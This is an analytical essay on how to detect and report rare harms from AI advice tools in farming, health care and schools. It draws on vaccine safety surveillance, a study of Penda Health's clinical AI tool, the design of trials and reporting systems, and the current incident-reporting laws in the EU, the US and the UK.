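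On 16 July 1999, less than 11 months after the vaccine was licensed, the CDC recommended suspending its use. Larger studies then confirmed the link. In one, infants were about 37 times as likely to have the obstruction three to seven days after a first dose as infants not given the vaccine (95% confidence interval 12.6 to 110). The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October.

CDC attributes this success to the illness being distinctive, appearing soon after vaccination, and occurring about once per 10,000 doses. Its staff consider delayed or gradual harms much harder to detect. Reports are therefore more likely to reveal that an AI tool's advice killed a crop overnight than that it led to a missed cancer or a slowly growing debt.

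### Why 70,000 infants were not enough

Because of RotaShield, the makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes the trial of RotaTeq, which enrolled about 70,000 infants in 11 countries. Staff phoned or visited the parents 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose and completed the safety follow-up for more than 99.9% of the infants.

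An independent board compared the number of cases in the two groups throughout the trial and could recommend stopping it. If RotaTeq had been as dangerous as RotaShield, the board would have had an 85% to 91% chance of seeing enough cases to recommend stopping. The vaccine could pass at the end only if few enough of the cases were in the vaccine group, for example no more than four out of eight.

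RotaTeq passed its trial, but it also causes intussusception, though much less often. *Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants* (2014) estimates about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 infants after the first dose, based on records of more than 500,000 first doses. At that rate, we would expect about half an extra case among the roughly 35,000 infants vaccinated in the trial.

Voluntary reports again gave the first hint in the United States, where there were 160 by September 2007. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* says that the overall rate was no higher than expected, but the cases clustered in the first week after vaccination, so researchers recommended further monitoring. Glass and Parashar point out in *Rotavirus Vaccines* that it took more than seven years to establish the risk. Officials kept both vaccines in use because, among the babies born in the United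 States each year, they prevent an estimated 53,000 hospital admissions and cause 45 to 213 bowel obstructions.

### Twelve safety reports at Penda

Penda Health has collected reports of individual harm since 2020. Any member of staff can file one, and the customer service team often does after hearing from a patient. The reports cover harm that could be related to a patient's care, including unavoidable harm. They also cover near misses, which are serious errors that hurt no one.

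Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits in early 2025 and examined the 12 reports filed over about ten weeks. Seven were about patients whose clinical officers had the AI tool, and five were about patients whose officers did not. The tool also ran silently for the officers without access, so reviewers could check what advice those officers would have seen.

| Reviewers' judgement | With the tool | Without it |
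|---|---|---|
| The tool's advice caused harm | 0 | Not applicable |
| The tool produced a warning that might have prevented or reduced the harm | 3, including one death | 3, including one death |
| The tool failed to suggest a safer alternative | 3 | 0 |
| The tool could not have helped | 1 | 2 |

The patient who died in the group without the tool was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The tool, running silently, had produced several red alerts recommending closer checks of the heart and lungs. The other patient who died was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The tool had recommended oxygen, but this was early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen. Nobody knows whether the officer saw them.

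In the three cases where the tool failed to suggest a safer alternative, officers misdiagnosed a child's stomach ulcer, prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and missed a positive test for a stomach infection. The reviewers concluded that the tool had not changed what happened in these visits. That is probably right if the officers ignored the tool. But if an officer took the lack of a warning as confirmation that the drug was safe, the tool contributed to the harm. A patient's record would not show which of these happened.

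The judgements about prevention also somewhat favour the tool, because they assume an officer would have followed a warning. Even after Penda coached its staff to respond to alerts, about 20% of visits in the AI group ended with a red alert unresolved.

Seventeen of the paper's 18 authors work for Penda or OpenAI, which supplied the model and funded the study. They call the case reviews independent and describe both deaths frankly, but outside reviewers might have distinguished differently between causing harm and failing to prevent it.

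Comparing seven reports with five reveals little about whether the tool is dangerous. Given the size of the groups, the true rate with the tool could be anywhere from about a third to five times the rate without it.

### Waiting for reports or phoning patients

Penda's passive system, which depends on somebody choosing to report, produced about 3 reports per 10,000 visits. In the later randomised trial, Agweyu and colleagues used active detection, phoning patients to ask what had happened, and found 33 serious adverse events among 9,691 patients, or about 34 per 10,000.

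The two counts measure different things, so they don't show that Penda's staff miss ten harms out of every eleven. The trial counted every death and hospital admission, whatever the cause, while Penda's reports concern possible problems with care, some of which involve no injury. The trial's reviewers decided that clinicians had managed all 33 serious events appropriately, so Penda's staff might have seen no reason to report any of them.

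The populations also differed because the trial excluded patients who needed emergency treatment, which should have lowered its count. The trial followed each patient for at least two weeks, whereas the earlier study counted visits, and one person could make several visits.

Deaths are easier to compare. At the trial's rate of six deaths among 9,691 patients, the earlier study should have had about 25, with a plausible range of 9 to 54. The safety reports included two deaths. Staff may have thought the other deaths had nothing to do with Penda's care, or may never have heard about them.

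During the earlier study, Penda routinely called patients eight days after a visit but reached only about 38% of them. About 3% of the patients it reached, or roughly 450 people, had gone to another clinic or hospital on their own initiative. Most of them probably had nothing serious, but Penda might not hear about an admission elsewhere unless somebody asks.

If the reporting system was still running during the trial, Penda could make a much better comparison by checking how many of the 33 serious events also led to a safety report. It could also check how many safety reports described problems that the phone calls missed, since a patient may not know that a pharmacist stopped a prescription for the wrong drug.

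### How much goes unreported

Drug safety researchers have measured under-reporting by searching intensively for side effects and then checking how many had reached the official system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. In studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%.

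Severe symptoms don't guarantee a report. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels off in sheets. Only 4% of 674 episodes reached the national reporting programme.

Multiplying the number of reports to correct for under-reporting gives too wide a range to show whether a tool is more dangerous than the alternative. If 6% of harms are reported, each report represents about 17 harms. But the middle half of the estimates implies reporting rates from 2% to 18%, so 12 reports could represent anywhere from 67 to 600 harms.

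Chatbot users may report harm even less often than patients report a drug's side effects. Someone who gets a rash after taking a new tablet can suspect the tablet, and a doctor or pharmacist may suspect it too. A farmer who follows bad advice from a chatbot may blame insects for the damage, and a patient whom a chatbot has wrongly reassured may die without anyone else knowing about the conversation. People who do suspect the advice may be embarrassed to have followed it, or may not know where to complain. Drugs already have official reporting systems, yet The Pharmaceutical Journal describes a review of 21 studies in which lack of awareness and confusion about reporting systems kept patients from reporting side effects.

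If FarmerChat seriously harmed 210 farmers, which is one user in 10,000, and 6% of those cases were reported, Digital Green would receive about 13 reports. If 1% were reported, it would receive two, perhaps from different countries and about different crops, and might reasonably treat them as unrelated.

Publicity can quickly change the reporting rate. Reports of bowel obstruction after RotaShield rose from 15 in early July 1999 to 112 by the end of the year, although doctors had largely stopped giving the vaccine in July. All 112 infants had fallen ill before mid-August, so a chart of reports by arrival date would have shown the problem growing while it was ending.

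The CDC estimates that about half of the cases after RotaShield went unreported. If that estimate refers to the final total, there were about 224 cases, and the 15 reports that prompted the suspension covered about 7% of them.

In that instance publicity mostly brought out real cases, but it can also produce false reports. After a news story about chatbots and psychosis, a family may look back at a relative's illness and blame a chatbot that had nothing to do with it. Reports that arrive before any publicity are therefore especially valuable, though there are fewer of them.

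### Comparing shares of reports

Drug regulators rarely know how many people have taken a drug or what share of side effects doctors report. They can partly avoid this problem with disproportionality analysis, which checks whether a particular harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product.

| | Crop killed by herbicide | Any other harm | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 12 | 188 | 200 |
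| All other chatbots | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |

Dead crops account for 12 of the 200 reports about chatbot A (6%) and 20 of the 2,000 reports about the others (1%). The proportional reporting ratio is 6% divided by 1%, or 6, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 12. The ratio is still 6 if only one harm in twenty leads to a report, provided the reporting rate is the same in all four cells of the table. This result would be a signal, and someone should then read the 12 reports and ask chatbot A about herbicides.

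The ratio doesn't measure risk. Chatbot A may have more farmers among its users, which would give it a high ratio even if its farming advice were unusually safe. Comparing Chatbot A only with other farm chatbots would help. But if they all run on the same model and make the same mistake, the ratio will be about 1 and the analysis won't detect the mistake.

Publicity about a different harm can also hide the signal. Suppose a newspaper reports that chatbot A encourages self-harm, and 400 people then report similar experiences. Reports of dead crops are now 12 of 600, or 2%, and the ratio falls from 6 to 2, although the chatbot's advice is killing as many crops as before.

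The method needs a large collection of reports about many products. Each report must name the product and describe the harm in standard terms, and duplicates must be removed. Reports about AI seldom meet these conditions. The loss of Wu's sesame, for example, could not go in either row of the table, because the chatbot is unknown. Even when a report names the chatbot, it may not give the model version, and a fault in one version could go unnoticed among reports about later ones.

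### What incident databases collect

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that anyone can submit to, has entries on both health and farming. Its entry on the loss of Wu's sesame relies on three press articles, one published a month afterward. The entry labels the parties involved as "alleged" and identifies the developer only as chatbot and language model developers in general. It lists "epistemic integrity" alongside Wu among those harmed, so an analyst counting injured people would have to leave that item out.

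Most cases probably reach such collections because someone found them newsworthy. A farmer who loses 10 hectares overnight makes a better story than a hundred farmers who each lose a tenth of their harvest. School cases may be especially hard to capture. If an AI tutor ignores a child's remark about violence at home, the child may not realise that anything went wrong, and a journalist can't see the conversation. If a pupil starts with homework and later confides in the same chatbot about suicide, the case could be recorded under mental health instead of education.

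Reiter describes the AI Incident Database as much larger but less carefully edited than the Human Line Project, a site that collects stories of harm from chatbots. Most people haven't heard of either, so coverage is uneven. Neither is an adverse event reporting system as *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues) defines the term. Such a system would be run by or with a government body and would specify which events to report and who must or may report them.

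These collections can't provide a rate of harm because they don't record how many people used each tool safely. The number of entries also doesn't show how many people were harmed. The AI Incident Database groups similar incidents with the same cause, harm and AI system under the first one reported. If one chatbot's advice ruined 50 farmers' sesame crops in the same way, all 50 cases could appear as a single incident. One incident can also have many reports, since several news outlets may cover the same person. If the number of entries doubled in a year, the reason could be that the tools became more dangerous, that more people used them or that journalists took more interest.

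The entries are more useful as a source of questions for testing new models.

### How to judge a single case

The medical journal article *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes one of the best-documented health cases, in which a 60-year-old man poisoned himself with sodium bromide. He had read about the dangers of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his salt with sodium bromide bought online. Three months later he arrived at an emergency department saying that his neighbour was poisoning him, and he began to hallucinate.

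Judging the case means answering two separate questions: whether bromide made him ill, and whether ChatGPT led him to take it.

The evidence that bromide caused the man's illness is very strong. Gulf News reports that laboratory results, including an apparently high chloride level, led the doctors to suspect bromide poisoning. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, according to *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide*, more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range (0.9 to 7.3). He had no history of psychiatric illness, and hallucinations and paranoia are known effects of bromide. Bromide poisoning has also been uncommon for decades, which makes coincidence unlikely.

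The evidence about ChatGPT is weaker. The doctors never saw the conversation and could only estimate which version he had used. They relied on what he told them after they had controlled his psychosis. Even if he remembered correctly, ChatGPT may have mentioned bromide as a substitute for chloride in cleaning or some other use, without recommending that anyone eat it. Asking the same model a similar question could show whether it tends to suggest bromide, but not what answer this man got, because answers depend on the wording of the question and the earlier conversation.

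A reviewer also has to ask what the patient would have done without ChatGPT. He had already decided to give up chloride and might have found bromide through an ordinary internet search. But few people choose bromide as a seasoning, so some specific piece of information probably led him to it. It seems reasonable to conclude that bromide almost certainly caused his illness and that ChatGPT probably led him to use it.

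The case report's title describes the poisoning as "influenced" by AI, which fits this evidence. Some coverage went further. Gulf News states as fact that the AI recommended sodium bromide, and Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticises a New York Post headline about "dangerous ChatGPT advice" for sensationalising the journal article. A database entry based on that headline would record more certainty than the doctors had.

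Live Science asked OpenAI about the case it reported in *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, and a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms of service. Terms that tell users to check the advice may affect who is legally responsible, but they don't affect whether the advice caused the poisoning.

The evidence about the chatbot is better in Wu's case, because a reporter could read the chat log. A doctor who suspects that a chatbot contributed to an illness should therefore ask the patient for a copy of the conversation before anyone deletes it.

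## Designing harm reporting

A doctor may settle one case by asking the patient for a copy of their conversation with the AI tool, but finding a harm that affects one user in 10,000 requires collecting such evidence routinely, often from people who don't suspect the tool. Trials are the easiest place to start because researchers know who has the tool and are already in touch with them.

### What a trial team should decide in advance

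Many medical journals expect authors to follow CONSORT, a set of checklists for reporting randomised trials. *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023) revised the guidance on harms because the 2004 version had made little difference. Among 522 trials, the share that reported each recommended item ranged from 9% to 69%. Published reports of psychiatric drug trials left out more than half of the deaths and suicides. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) has since updated the main checklist. The explanations in the harms guidance are still a good basis for planning a trial of AI advice, because researchers can't properly report how they looked for a harm unless they chose the method beforehand.

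A team should begin by listing the harms it expects. Drug researchers can start from a document that lists a drug's known adverse reactions, but no such document exists for advice. *Recommendations on recording harms in randomised controlled trials of behaviour change interventions* (Papaioannou, Hamer-Kiwacz and colleagues, 2024) covers trials of interventions such as therapy and lifestyle programmes, which resemble AI advice because they work by changing what people do. It cites a review in which only 15% of trial protocols listed expected harms. Another 10% did not record harms, on the grounds that a behavioural intervention was not expected to cause any.

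They recommend working out how the intervention could backfire, searching for harms from similar interventions, and asking the people it would affect. For example, a team testing an AI school tutor might suspect that pupils who confide in it will stop confiding in teachers. It could then look for harms in studies of other chatbots, and ask pupils, parents and school counsellors what else could go wrong.

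The list of harms to report should include more than medical events. Drug researchers' definition of a serious adverse event does not cover a ruined crop or an unpayable debt. Papaioannou and colleagues give the example of a teenager who runs away during a trial of family therapy. Nobody is ill, but the trial team would want to know within days.

Researchers also have to ask about each harm at the right time. Junqueira and colleagues describe a trial that looked for a dangerous reaction to the blood thinner heparin during the first five days after surgery. The reaction develops 5 to 14 days after treatment starts, so the trial was unlikely to find it. A team studying a farm advice tool should phone farmers about herbicide damage within two weeks of spraying, and about debt after the harvest. The callers should not work for the developer or know which group each farmer is in. An open question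 ("Has anything gone wrong?") and a list of specific harms get different answers, so the team should use both and publish the exact wording.

Judging the cause of an event is harder. Junqueira and colleagues warn that people who know which group a participant is in may judge causes unfairly. But reviewers have to read a chatbot's advice to tell whether it killed a crop, and reading it reveals the group. A team can divide the work between two pairs of reviewers. The first pair decides what happened and how serious it was, without knowing the group. The second pair then reads the conversation and judges whether the advice contributed. The published report should give both pairs' findings, so that readers can compare all serious events between the groups even if they distrust the judgements about cause.

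The protocol should also specify what will pause the trial. A monitoring board with a general power to recommend a pause, like the one in the Penda trial, still has to decide how many events are too many. Suppose the two groups are equally large and the board looks at the first ten serious events from any cause. If the tool makes no difference, the chance that eight or more are in the tool group is about 5.5%, and for nine or more it is about 1%. The board could agree to review all ten cases within days if eight are in the tool group, and to stop enrolling people if nine are.

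A rule based only on counts would often miss a real increase in harm. If the tool doubled the rate of serious events, the chance of seeing eight or more would be only about 30%. So one case that reviewers trace to a wrong answer should be enough to switch off the feature that gave it until someone finds out why the answer was wrong.

Researchers should report on harms even if none occurred, and should not omit harms that fall below a frequency threshold. A common threshold, 5% of participants, would exclude every harm discussed here. Junqueira and colleagues also advise against using the word "safe", which appears in the abstract of the Penda trial.

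### What trials of medical AI leave out

*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (CONSORT-AI) extends CONSORT to AI trials and adds a duty to look for errors as well as injuries. Researchers should describe any analysis of the system's errors and how they identified them, or explain why they did no such analysis. The guideline's rationale is that an error that is hard to foresee could be catastrophic once many people use the system.

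*Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 reports of medical trials, nearly all of them of language models. Only 27 (36.5%) fully reported an error analysis or explained its absence, and only 17 (23%) fully reported the version of the AI. The scoring was strict, giving only partial credit to a report that named the model but didn't say whether it had changed during the trial. Even so, a reader who learns of a dangerous fault in one version of a model often can't tell from a trial report whether the participants used that version.

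Nine of the reports cited CONSORT-AI. They were more complete in some respects, but Ko and colleagues found no significant difference in how well they reported errors or versions. With so few reports, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. Journals could require papers to report errors and versions before accepting them, which would probably help more than another checklist.

### Why farm and school trials seldom have a monitoring board

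Monitoring boards exist largely because funders insist on them. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials, the US National Institutes of Health requires one for most randomised clinical trials it supports that run at several sites and pose any material risk. A ministry or foundation that pays for a trial of farm advice may have no such rule.

The registrations of the FarmerChat trial in Kenya and Google's trial in Sierra Leone, both AI trials outside health care, list no outcome specifically about harm. A registration may omit a monitoring board even if the trial has one, so these entries are better evidence that the teams had no list of serious harms than that nobody was monitoring for harm.

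Health care researchers don't always have a list either. *The recording of adverse events from psychological treatments in clinical trials* examined 91 publicly funded British trials and found that researchers often failed to specify, record or report adverse events. Whether researchers believe that talk and advice are harmless seems to matter at least as much as their field.

Development researchers need ethics approval, but an ethics committee mainly judges the plan before the trial starts, whereas a monitoring board reviews the data as they arrive. Evans (2021), in *Towards Improved and More Transparent Ethics in Randomised Controlled Trials*, argues that approval is no substitute for thinking about the risks directly. He points out that programmes that encourage people to invest in a new product expose them to losses. Khera (2024), in *Some questions of ethics in randomized controlled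 trials*, draws mainly on trials in India and objects that sometimes nobody is held accountable when something goes wrong.

Many farm trials survey people only before and after the season, so a board would have no data to review during it. Monthly phone calls would provide some. A funder could also appoint one board for all its AI trials, with an agronomist, a doctor, a child-protection specialist and a statistician. This would cost less than a board for each trial, and the shared board might notice the same fault in two countries.

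Evans describes a trial in Rwanda that gave some teachers a different contract from the one they had applied for, and added a signing bonus so that no recruit would be worse off. A trial of a farming chatbot could similarly promise to compensate farmers for crops lost by following its advice, which would give them a reason to report losses. Some would make false claims, but an agronomist could check claims against the farmer's conversation with the chatbot and the state of the field.

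### A reporting system for a tool in use

After a tool's general release, nobody follows up with every user, and most harms go unreported. Gailmard and colleagues list the choices involved in designing a reporting system, including which events it covers and how it protects people who report harms. The details of these choices matter a great deal for AI advice.

People should be able to report harm by voice, in the language they use with the tool, and without opening the app, since someone who has lost a crop may have deleted it. A free callback service would let farmers report even if they have no phone credit. Software can transcribe the calls, but the provider should keep the recordings because speech recognition makes more mistakes in languages with little training data. The chatbot can also offer to take a report when a user writes something like "the plants died after I sprayed".

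Many of the people a tool harms can't report the harm because they are dead, very ill or too young. Clinicians, agricultural extension workers (advisers who visit farms) and teachers see the consequences and can report for them. A teacher who finds that an AI tutor ignored a child's remark about violence should follow the school's child-protection procedure before filing a report, and should leave the child's name out of the report.

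**Severity and deadline.** A shared scale lets reviewers deal with the worst cases first. The one below is a suggestion.

| Level | Farm | Health | School | Provider informs reviewers within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hazard, nobody harmed | Farmer notices a wrong dose | Patient ignores advice to wait | Teacher picks up a disclosure the tutor missed | A month, as a count |
| 2. Harm that is not serious | Part of a plot lost | An extra clinic visit | Pupil upset for several days | 14 days |
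| 3. Serious harm | Season's crop lost | Hospital admission or lasting injury | Self-harm or continuing abuse | 72 hours |
| 4. Death, or serious harm to several people | Fatal poisoning | Death after false reassurance | Suicide | 24 hours |

The reporting deadline should run from when the provider learns of the harm, not from when it accepts that its tool was responsible, so that a slow investigation doesn't delay the report. Reviewers should record severity separately from likely cause, because a death needs prompt review even if its link to the tool is doubtful.

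When a report arrives, the provider should immediately preserve the conversation, the model version and the hidden instructions that the developer gave the model. It should also keep old versions running privately so that reviewers can ask them the same question again. Some crop losses appear only at harvest, so a provider that deletes conversations after 30 days will have nothing left to preserve. It could instead keep conversations encrypted for a year and let staff open one only after a report or with the user's permission.

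To turn reports into rates, reviewers need to know how many people used each version of the tool, so providers should publish monthly user numbers by version, language and broad topic. Suppose reviewers receive 12 reports of dead crops from users of one model version and 6 from users of another. If the first version had 600,000 users and the second had 100,000, the rates are 2 and 6 per 100,000, so the version with fewer reports looks three times as dangerous. This comparison is fair only if users of both versions are equally likely to report.

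**Independent review and feedback.** Reports should go directly to the reviewers at the same time as to the provider, which has an interest in attributing harm to other causes, such as the weather. The reviewers should then tell the reporter what they concluded and what has changed. An extension worker who spends twenty minutes on a report and never hears back is unlikely to file another.

### A sample report

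The case below is invented. It involves 2,4-D, a herbicide that farmers use on maize because it kills broadleaf weeds and spares grasses. Beans are broadleaf plants, and many Kenyan farmers grow them between the rows of maize.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Received | 12 May, by phone, in Kikuyu |
| Reporter | Extension worker, with the farmer's permission |
| What happened | All the beans in a mixed field of 0.4 hectares died within two weeks of spraying; the maize survived |
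| Advice followed | "Spray 2,4-D to control broadleaf weeds in maize" |
| Conversation | Preserved; the farmer had mentioned the beans three messages earlier |
| Version | App 3.2, with the model and instructions in use on 24 April |
| Severity | Level 3: the beans were the farmer's only cash crop |
| Other possible causes | Drift from a neighbour's field, ruled out; an unsprayed corner of beans is healthy |
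| Without the tool | The farmer would have weeded by hand |
| Reviewers' judgement | Two agronomists, working separately: advice very probably caused the loss |
| Users exposed | 9,400 asked this version about weeds in maize; 180 others had mentioned beans and got the same advice |
| Action | Warning to the 180 within a day; feature blocked for mixed fields; question added to the test set |
| Feedback | Farmer and extension worker phoned on 19 May |

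The entry on exposed users is the most valuable part because it lets the provider look for other cases after a single report. Suppose the provider phones the 180 other farmers who got the advice and finds that 11 of them also lost their beans but hadn't reported it, perhaps because they blamed a disease. The provider now knows of 12 losses instead of one and can warn those who haven't sprayed yet. It also has a rough rate of loss, 12 in 181, which voluntary reports could not supply.

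The entry on what the farmer would otherwise have done is easy to forget. If she would have asked a dealer who also recommends 2,4-D for mixed fields, the chatbot's advice was still wrong but caused no additional loss.

### What the law requires now

Whether a provider must report a harm depends mostly on how the law classifies its product, and much less on how severe the harm is. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them, or 10 days if someone has died. Serious incidents include serious harm to property as well as to health, so a ruined crop could qualify. But the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include farm advice or general health advice. It does include systems for triaging emergency patients and systems that evaluate what pupils have learned, even if only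 to steer their learning, so some AI tutors probably count as high-risk.

The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A postponement would affect tutors and triage systems, but the farm app would fall outside Article 73 either way.

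Medical device law is stricter for the products it covers. US manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused or contributed to, usually within 30 days. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again, so a missed emergency can require a report even if the patient survives unhurt. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had 15 days to report most serious incidents, and patients and clinicians can report problems through the Yellow Card scheme. Whether software is a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. A general chatbot whose provider says it is not for diagnosis or treatment will usually fall outside these rules, even if many people use it to decide whether to see a doctor.

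California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, apply to developers of the most powerful models. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident under SB 53 and 72 hours under the RAISE Act. Both laws are aimed at catastrophes. SB 53 covers events such as losing control of a model. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If a chatbot's medical advice killed 100 people in separate incidents, those deaths would not meet that definition.

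The table applies each law to three cases: a farm app's advice ruins a crop, a health chatbot misses an emergency, and a school tutor mishandles a pupil's disclosure of self-harm.

| Law | Ruined crop | Missed emergency | Mishandled disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No report | Report only if the tool is high-risk and the patient is seriously harmed | Report only if the tutor is high-risk and the pupil is seriously harmed |
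| US device reporting | No report | Report if the tool is a medical device and the error did, or could if repeated, cause serious harm | No report for an ordinary school tutor |
| UK device reporting | No report | Report if the tool is a medical device and the incident is serious | No report for an ordinary school tutor |
| California SB 53 | No report | No report | No report |
| New York RAISE Act | No report | No report | No report |

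For AI that is itself a medical device, most reports in the EU go through medical device law instead of Article 73.

Two other laws partly fill the gaps. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. This could cover a death after a chatbot's medical advice, if the developer learns of it. From July 2027, California's SB 243 will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That figure will leave out users in crisis whose disclosures the chatbot missed, and an AI school tutor may not count as a companion chatbot under the law.

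Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which regulates medical devices, decided that Penda's AI tool fell outside its remit, Agweyu and colleagues report. That may be defensible, since a clinical officer makes every decision and US law also exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided they can check the basis of the advice themselves. The gap in regulation did little harm during the trial, because an ethics committee and a monitoring board received every report of a death or hospital admission. But if a clinic uses the same tool in ordinary care, without those arrangements, and a patient dies after a false green light, Kenyan device rules would not require anyone to report the death.

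### The case for a general system, and the objections

Gailmard and colleagues propose a government-backed reporting system for AI in the United States. Developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events, and anyone could report less serious ones voluntarily. Reports would go to an existing system if a suitable one exists. For example, the FDA would receive those about medical devices. The researchers compare 11 existing systems, which cover drugs, vaccines, vehicles, aviation, computer security, personal data and AI in general. None is specifically for farming or schools, so those reports would have to go somewhere new, perhaps to the agriculture and education ministries.

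Coleman and Pencina, who prefer voluntary surveillance, worry that compliance costs would delay useful products. They also expect manufacturers to take part willingly, because finding a fault early protects them from lawsuits.

Handling reports need not be expensive. Suppose one in 1,000 of FarmerChat's 2.1 million users files a report each month. Sorting these 2,100 reports at five minutes each would take 175 hours. If 2% might involve serious harm and each needs four hours of expert review, that adds 168 hours. Two or three full-time staff could do all of this work. Even one employee would be expensive for a non-profit with 20,000 users, so small providers should be able to share a service for handling reports.

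The same calculation partly addresses the concern that there would be too many trivial reports. Gailmard and colleagues share this concern, so they want mandatory reporting to start with narrowly defined, severe events. A few questions at the start of a call (Did anyone die or go to hospital? Did you lose most of a crop?) would sort most reports before an expert saw them. Publicity could still multiply the number of reports overnight, so reviewers need a rule for reading the serious ones first.

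Privacy is a stronger objection, because a useful report contains a conversation that the user may have wanted to keep private. Reviewers can remove names and publish only totals, but they can't judge what caused the harm without reading the conversation. Users should still be able to report a harm without sharing it, even though this makes the report much weaker evidence. Keeping reports from the public is also risky. Coleman and Pencina describe an FDA programme that withheld many reports about medical devices until 2019, which left health care providers uneasy about devices the agency had approved.

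Fear of liability may be the biggest obstacle to reporting, since a provider's lawyers will see every report as evidence for a future claimant. Aviation has partly solved this problem by letting pilots and others report mistakes to a system run by NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences. NASA removes identifying details, and people who report get protection from civil liability and from some FAA penalties. Gailmard and colleagues credit the scheme with improving the industry's safety culture, and they suggest similar protection for AI companies that report promptly, unless the companies were wilfully negligent.

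The analogy with pilots suits an extension worker who passed on an app's bad advice and is afraid of losing her job, but it suits a company less well. A pilot is on board the plane and so has a strong reason to want the fault fixed, whereas a provider may lose nothing when a farmer's crop dies. Protection should therefore cover reporting without limiting the victim's rights. A regulator could agree not to fine a provider for a fault it reported within 72 hours, while the farmer could still obtain a record of the conversation and claim compensation.

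Voluntary reporting by companies seems too weak for serious harm, but a legal duty to report is not enough by itself, because a provider can report only the harms it knows about. One that never asks its users what happened will have nothing to report and will look safe. The law should require providers of widely used tools to run a working channel for users to report harm, publish their user numbers, and report the serious cases they find. An inspector could check the channel by phoning in test reports in several languages. If all 30 of 30 test reports reached the reviewers on time, the rule of three would put the share of reports that arrive late or not at all at no more than about 10%, with 95% confidence.
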